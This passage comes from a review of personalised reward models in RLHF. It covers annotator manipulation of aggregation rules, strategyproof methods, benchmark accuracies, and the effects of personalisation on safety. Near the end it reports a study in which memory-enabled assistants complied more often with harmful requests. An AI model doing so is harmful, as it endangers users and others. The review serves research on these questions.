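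Another theorem shows that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views without losing too much calibration. The theorem is of little use where people disagree a lot. Removing outliers loses less calibration when the definition of an outlier is stricter, but even a moderate definition counts a model as an outlier only if it disagrees with people more than three times as often as the best single model could. On MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so the best model disagrees with people at least 37% of the time. No model could disagree more than three times as often, because that would be over 100% of the time.

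A developer can use the set to show the user a range of answers, let the user pick a reward model, or sample one at random according to the weights. Sampling keeps minority views represented and counteracts the tendency of trained models to give everyone similar answers. Halpern and colleagues also argue that a small set is less likely to create echo chambers than full personalisation. However, sampling sometimes gives people answers they dislike. For highly contested or sensitive questions, the researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal may be better.

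### Why annotators might misreport

All these rules treat annotators' answers as honest, but an annotator who cares about the finished model may get a result they prefer by lying. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators rank a first, b second and c third, and b wins in a pooled model if everyone answers honestly. If that 55% all claim to rank b last, a's average win rate stays at 55% while b's falls from 72.5% to 45%, and a wins.

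Protecting the worst off can let a single annotator change the result by misreporting their preferences. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators report how strongly they favour each of two responses. One reports 60–40 and all the others report 20–80. The rule takes the lowest support for each response, 20 and 40, and rescales these to 33–67. If the first annotator instead reports 87–13, the lowest figures become 20 and 13, which rescale to the 60–40 that annotator wanted. The number of other annotators doesn't affect this result.

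*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that an annotator can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF in a similar way. In one example, response a has ½ unit of each of two features, and response b has ¾ of the first and none of the second. Annotator 1 values only the first feature, with a weight of 1, and annotator 2 gives both a weight of ½. Response a is worth ½ to each annotator, while b is worth ¾ to annotator 1 and ⅜ to annotator 2, so the worst-off rule picks a. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, a appears to be worth 0 to annotator 1 and the rule picks b.

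A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best average. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. By this theorem, a strategyproof rule without randomness must always follow the same person's preferences when there are three or more possible outcomes.

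Park and colleagues get around this limit by charging each annotator for the harm their report does to the others, as in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. Suppose three people support response A at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and harm is the squared distance from a person's view to the result. The result is the average, 0.4. Without the third person it would have been 0.2, so that person pays 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. Their total loss is 0.16 from the distance plus 0.08 from the payment, or 0.24. Exaggerating to 1.0 would move the result closer to their view but raise the payment to 0.142 and the total loss to 0.253.

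The drawback is that people with unusual views pay more for being honest. The other two annotators pay only 0.02 each. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that a company could adjust annotators' pay. Either would probably discourage the minorities that a developer most needs to hear from.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments by using the median. Their method fits weights to each annotator's comparisons, takes the median weight on each feature, and trains the model for the resulting reward, with some caution to allow for estimation error. If five annotators give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. If the fourth annotator exaggerates to 100, the median stays at 3, but the average rises from 3 to 22.2.

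This avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that the model can vary each feature independently. With limited data, annotators still have a small incentive to misreport, which shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons. Keeping the estimation term in the error bound constant also requires four times as many comparisons from each annotator whenever the number of annotators doubles.

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that their method approaches the best average as annotators and comparisons increase. This requires the median to approach the average, which fails when preferences are lopsided. If 70% of annotators give warmth a weight of 1 and 30% give it −9, the median is 1 and the average is −2. The method would make the model warmer, and adding annotators would not change that. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration, but it also ignores preferences that really are strong.

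Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. This rule also removes the reason to lie, because lying can't change who gets picked and gives the chosen person a worse result. In the warm-and-brisk example, it produces the proportional 70–30 split, so encouraging honesty is another argument for proportional rules. The rule does badly when everyone has a different favourite but would be nearly as happy with the same compromise, because it never picks the compromise.

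## Tests of personalised reward models on new people

Developers who want to personalise a reward model have to choose between methods that their inventors mostly tested on different data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods, including simple baselines, on the same three datasets. It examines how well each method serves people with minority preferences, whether the method can adapt to a new person, and how personalising affects a reward model's judgement of safety and reasoning. Only one of the three datasets contains choices made by people.

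### Four measures of a dataset

P-SOUPS uses simulated people who differ in the expertise, detail and style they want, with two opposite preferences on each. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models in place of people and treats the response each model scores higher as its choice. The choices made by real people come from OpenAI's Reddit summaries (TL;DR), where Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had made the most comparisons.

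| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the choices | 6 simulated people | 5 real annotators | 8 reward models |
| Comparisons | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Each person's agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Consistency within a person | Perfect by design | Unknown | Perfect by design |

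The first measure is disagreement between people. The share of pairs with any disagreement depends partly on how many people judge them. If each person independently dissents 10% of the time, five people will disagree on 41% of pairs and eight people on 57%. Random error also causes disagreement. Five annotators with identical preferences who each erred independently on one pair in eight would disagree on 49% of the pairs they all judged, the same as in TL;DR. But they would split three to two on only 12% of pairs, compared with 27% in the data, so real differences in preference or some unusually difficult pairs must account for the additional splits.

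Consistency within a person is how reliably someone makes the same choice again. Dong and colleagues could not measure it for the Reddit annotators, so they assume it is at most 0.9, by analogy with the reliability that psychologists expect of survey scales. This limit may be too high, since the ten people who repeated chatbot comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched their earlier choices only 68% of the time.

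A minority annotator is someone who agrees with the majority on less than half of pairs. PersonalLLM has a clear example, who agrees on 33%. P-SOUPS has none by this definition, even though its annotators disagree about everything, because opposite preferences cancel out and leave everyone's agreement with the majority near 50%.

The last measure, room for personalisation, is the gap between a pooled reward model's accuracy and people's own consistency. It is 51 points for P-SOUPS and 26 for PersonalLLM. For TL;DR it would also be 26 points, given an assumed ceiling of 90% and the pooled model's accuracy of 64%. However, each TL;DR annotator agrees with the majority at least 81% of the time, so a pooled model that predicted the majority perfectly would close most of that gap without any personalisation.

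### What the eight methods achieved

The table gives pairwise accuracy on seen annotators with the most training data:

| Method | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 65% | 62% |
| Three of the person's comparisons in a language model's prompt | 48% | 49% | 51% |
| Pooled reward model | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Annotator ID in the reward model's prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
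| Separate reward model for each person | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | 51% | 59% | 81% |
| P-RLHF | 86% | 68% | 88% |

Dong and colleagues report gaps between methods of up to 36%, which matches the difference on P-SOUPS between P-RLHF and the model with annotator IDs in its prompt. Training a separate model for each person is a strong baseline, but P-RLHF, which also learns from other people's choices, beat it by up to 6 points. P-RLHF needed plenty of data to do this. With 1,000 comparisons from P-SOUPS, it scored 55% and the separate models scored 74%.

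The results for real annotators are much weaker. On TL;DR, only P-RLHF beat the existing reward model, by 3 points.

VPL and the pooled model had the same accuracy on PersonalLLM, to the nearest percentage point, for each of the eight people. The posterior collapse that Kim and Kim describe would produce this pattern, but a copying error in the table could also explain it.

Most of these methods used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, so the rankings may not hold for newer models. Dong and colleagues suggest that placing comparisons in the prompt failed because of that model's limits.

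### How to test a new person

Researchers hold out some annotators completely. They then divide each held-out person's comparisons into an adaptation set and a test set. All pairs from one prompt have to stay in the same set to prevent leakage.

Cai and colleagues used this protocol for PRISM and the Reddit data, with half the people unseen in training and half of each person's data reserved for testing. They first removed PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations and Reddit annotators with fewer than 50 comparisons. This makes the tests more reliable, but it excludes the people a developer would know least about.

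The average can then weight either comparisons or people equally. Suppose eight people with majority preferences supply 100 test comparisons each, and two with minority preferences supply 10 each:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each majority person | 80% | 76% |
| Accuracy for each minority person | 30% | 76% |
| Average by comparison | 78.8% | 76% |
| Average by person | 70% | 76% |

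Averaging over all comparisons favours Model 1, even though it does worse than chance for a fifth of the people. Published tables can mix the two methods of averaging. In the Chatbot Arena test of PerSPL, Xu and colleagues scored VPL and PAL over all pairs together but averaged the other methods by person, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

Averaging accuracy over people can still hide poor results for a small minority. On PersonalLLM, the pooled model's accuracy averaged 72% across the eight people but was only 35% for the person in the minority. P-RLHF raised that person's accuracy to 57%, and a separate model raised it to 71%. A test should therefore also report accuracy for the people a method serves worst, if they have enough test comparisons to measure it. With seven comparisons and a true accuracy of 65%, one person's measured accuracy has a standard error of 18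 percentage points.

Dong and colleagues tested adaptation to new people only on PersonalLLM. GPO scored 83% with 30 comparisons from the new person and 85% with 100 or 300, while the pooled model scored 74%. GPO matched a separate model trained on about 100,000 of the new person's comparisons. Using the model of the most similar existing person gave 73–75%, and briefly fine-tuning the pooled model on the new comparisons gave 71–73%.

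GPO adapted quickly, but the new people may have been easy to adapt to. PersonalLLM creates new people by blending the eight reward models. If Dong and colleagues' new people were blends of this kind, GPO only had to estimate the weights of the blend. GPO scored 59% on the real Reddit annotators, below the pooled model, which is a reason not to expect it to adapt as quickly to real people.

### Newer tests with real annotators

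Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, retested several methods with newer base models. For PRISM, they trained on 1,232 people and adapted to 139 others, who had about 14 comparisons each. These are the accuracies on the new people's full test sets:

| Method | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.5% |
| PReF | 62.7% |
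| PAL | 62.5% |
| VPL | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 56.5% |

None of the personalised models beat the pooled one. The paper's main text gives the pooled model 77.9%, but that figure uses only one test comparison per person. The pooled result looks reliable, since Raj independently got 64.0% on 278 unseen PRISM participants with a larger model. LoRe's result looks less reliable, since three teams have reported 71.0%, 63.1% and 56.5% for it on new PRISM participants. Rezk and colleagues attribute such conflicts partly to released code that does not reproduce published results and to papers that omit a pooled baseline. They also had to alter PReF so that it could score single responses, so their version is not an exact replication.

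Results on simulated people therefore carry over poorly to real ones. The best method in Dong and colleagues' tests beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS and 14 on PersonalLLM, but by only 4 on the Reddit annotators, and it showed no gain on PRISM. Simulated people never contradict themselves, they can supply unlimited comparisons, and their designers usually make them disagree with each other more than real people do. Simulations are still useful for ruling out methods, because there is little reason to try a method on PRISM if it cannot separate the consistent people in P-SOUPS.

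### Test-time training

The small adaptation sets in PRISM make it important to use each comparison well. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published preference-aligned test-time training, the method mentioned earlier that stores a person's choices in some of the model's weights. The update for one person is

W_person = W + η Σ v(k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here k is a list of numbers that the network computes at the end of a response, v is a direction associated with higher rewards, η is the step size, and the sum runs over the person's comparisons. A new response's reward rises if its k resembles those of the responses the person chose, and falls if its k resembles those of the responses they rejected.

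Suppose someone picks a response with k = (2, 0) over one with k = (0, 1). The difference is (2, −1), so a new response with k = (1, 0) gains 2 units of reward and one with k = (0, 1) loses 1. The update takes only one pass through the network, and the examples no longer take up space in the prompt. This made scoring 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as using examples in the prompt and at least six times as fast as fine-tuning for each person.

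Reversing the labels in a person's examples changed 78% of the method's previously correct predictions, compared with 14% when the examples were in the prompt. The method's accuracy was up to 5.85 points higher than that of the best competing method. On PersonalLLM, it scored 61.3% and 62.5% with two small base models, while Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling scored 58.2% and 57.4%.

GPO and VPL scored about 50% in the same PersonalLLM test, far below the 81% and 74% that Dong and colleagues found. The newer test used smaller models, but it was probably also much harder, because the pooled model fell from 74% to about 50% too. Wang and colleagues used only simulated people, so PRISM would be the obvious next test.

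### From accurate scores to better replies

Users see a model's replies, not its reward scores. Training a separate language model for every user is expensive, so Rezk and colleagues used reward-guided decoding, in which one language model proposes likely next words and the system picks the word with the highest value of

log-probability + λ × personal reward

where λ sets the influence of the reward. They defined policy accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which this combined score, added up over the whole response, is higher for the chosen response.

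They then ranked the methods by reward accuracy and by policy accuracy, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the Reddit data, τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model, so the rankings agreed on only 54–66% of pairs. On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. These estimates are imprecise. Only eight methods in the Reddit test have both scores, and τ between two unrelated rankings of eight methods has a standard deviation of 0.29.

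Policy accuracy still only measures how a system ranks existing responses. Rezk and colleagues therefore built Pref-LaMP, which asks a model to write a title for a researcher's abstract and counts how many words it shares with the real title. Here τ between reward accuracy and word overlap was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15. (Raj attributes the 0.08–0.31 range to Pref-LaMP, but it comes from the Reddit data.)

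With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the pooled reward model and LoRe both gave an overlap score of 46.0, although pairwise accuracy was 85% for the pooled model and 66% for LoRe. Without any reward model, the score was 45.5. The rewards evidently had little influence on the wording, so the result may reflect a weakness of reward-guided decoding, which applies a model trained on complete responses to unfinished ones. Pref-LaMP is also a strange test of personal taste, because the rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper on a similar topic. A model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without knowing anything about the author.

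Putting relevant examples from the same author in the prompt raised the overlap score to 48.9. Dong and colleagues had found this useless with Llama 2. Newer models probably help, but the tasks also differ. Pref-LaMP's examples include titles the author wrote, which the model can imitate, while a comparison between two chatbot replies contains nothing in the user's own style.

Another option is to generate several complete replies and choose the best. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found that the closest match to a user's own text kept improving as they sampled more replies, but that choosing with general reward models achieved little of this gain. Some of the improvement is luck, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a reply that happens to share the user's words. They also trained a small model to predict how much a reply overlaps with the user's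 text, and it chose better than four general reward models on all nine datasets.

Existing reward models reached at most 75.9% accuracy on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026). Their ranking on this benchmark predicted the quality of the resulting replies better than their rankings on earlier benchmarks did, but a language model judged that quality. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from both trained reward models and the stronger AI judges had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised replies. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, and they were not the users the replies were meant for.

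### Who benefits from personalisation

Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, compared replies written with and without a short profile of the user. The 1,000 requests came from a Chinese AI assistant's logs, and the profiles covered things like age, education, region and how the person had used the like and dislike buttons. A personalised reward model judged the replies to requests from five kinds of user:

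| User's feedback habits | Preferred the reply written with the profile |
|---|---|
| Expressive | 62.8% |
| Critical | 61.3% |
| Lenient | 43.9% |
| Silent | 39.5% |
| Light | 38.1% |

The overall figure is 45.2% because silent and light users make up 65.6% of the sample. Weighting the groups equally gives 49.9%, which suggests that personalisation makes no difference. But it seems to help some users and annoy others, which neither average shows.

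The judge was fairly reliable. On 800 pairs where the user's choice was known, it was right 76.9% of the time without user profiles and 81.9% with them, close to the human annotators' 82.7%. Nearly all the improvement came from pairs whose replies differed in style or in how well they fitted the user's long-term preferences. The profile also affected the main result. The judge chose the ordinary reply 62.5% of the time without the profile and 54.8% with it. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, so most of the effect came from having the right user's details. The same check would be useful for reward models, with another person's adaptation set in place of the scrambled profile.

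Hong and colleagues also found that profiles were less useful later in a conversation. The judge preferred the personalised reply 50.2% of the time when there was no earlier dialogue, but 39.6% after four or more turns, perhaps because the user had already made clear what they wanted.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of ratings rather than comparisons. The algorithms made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared range of the scale. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error from 20 points to about 25.

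The number of ratings an annotator had supplied made no significant difference. The study compared different annotators instead of giving the same person more or less data, so this result does not show that adaptation data are useless. The effect of disagreement is also hard to interpret, because some of the annotators who disagreed most may have answered carelessly.

### The cost to safety and reasoning

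To measure side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench:

| Further training | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% |
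| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% |

They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning and call this a "personalization tax". The name is misleading, because the pooled model lost more than the separate models on every dataset. On P-SOUPS, the separate models lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, while the pooled model lost 22 and 26. Training on these comparisons seems to have caused the damage, and pooling contradictory choices made it worse. Training on the real Reddit data did little harm to either kind of model.

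Personalisation can still create safety problems after training. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that remember facts about their users. In most categories of harmful request, these assistants complied more often than the same models without a memory, even when the stored facts were innocent. The effect was largest in assistants that retrieved detailed memories and smaller in those that stored more abstract summaries.

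Users may want some of the changes that a test counts as risky. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of adapting to a user's emotional state, which may be welcome from a companion chatbot but is out of place in an answer to a factual question.
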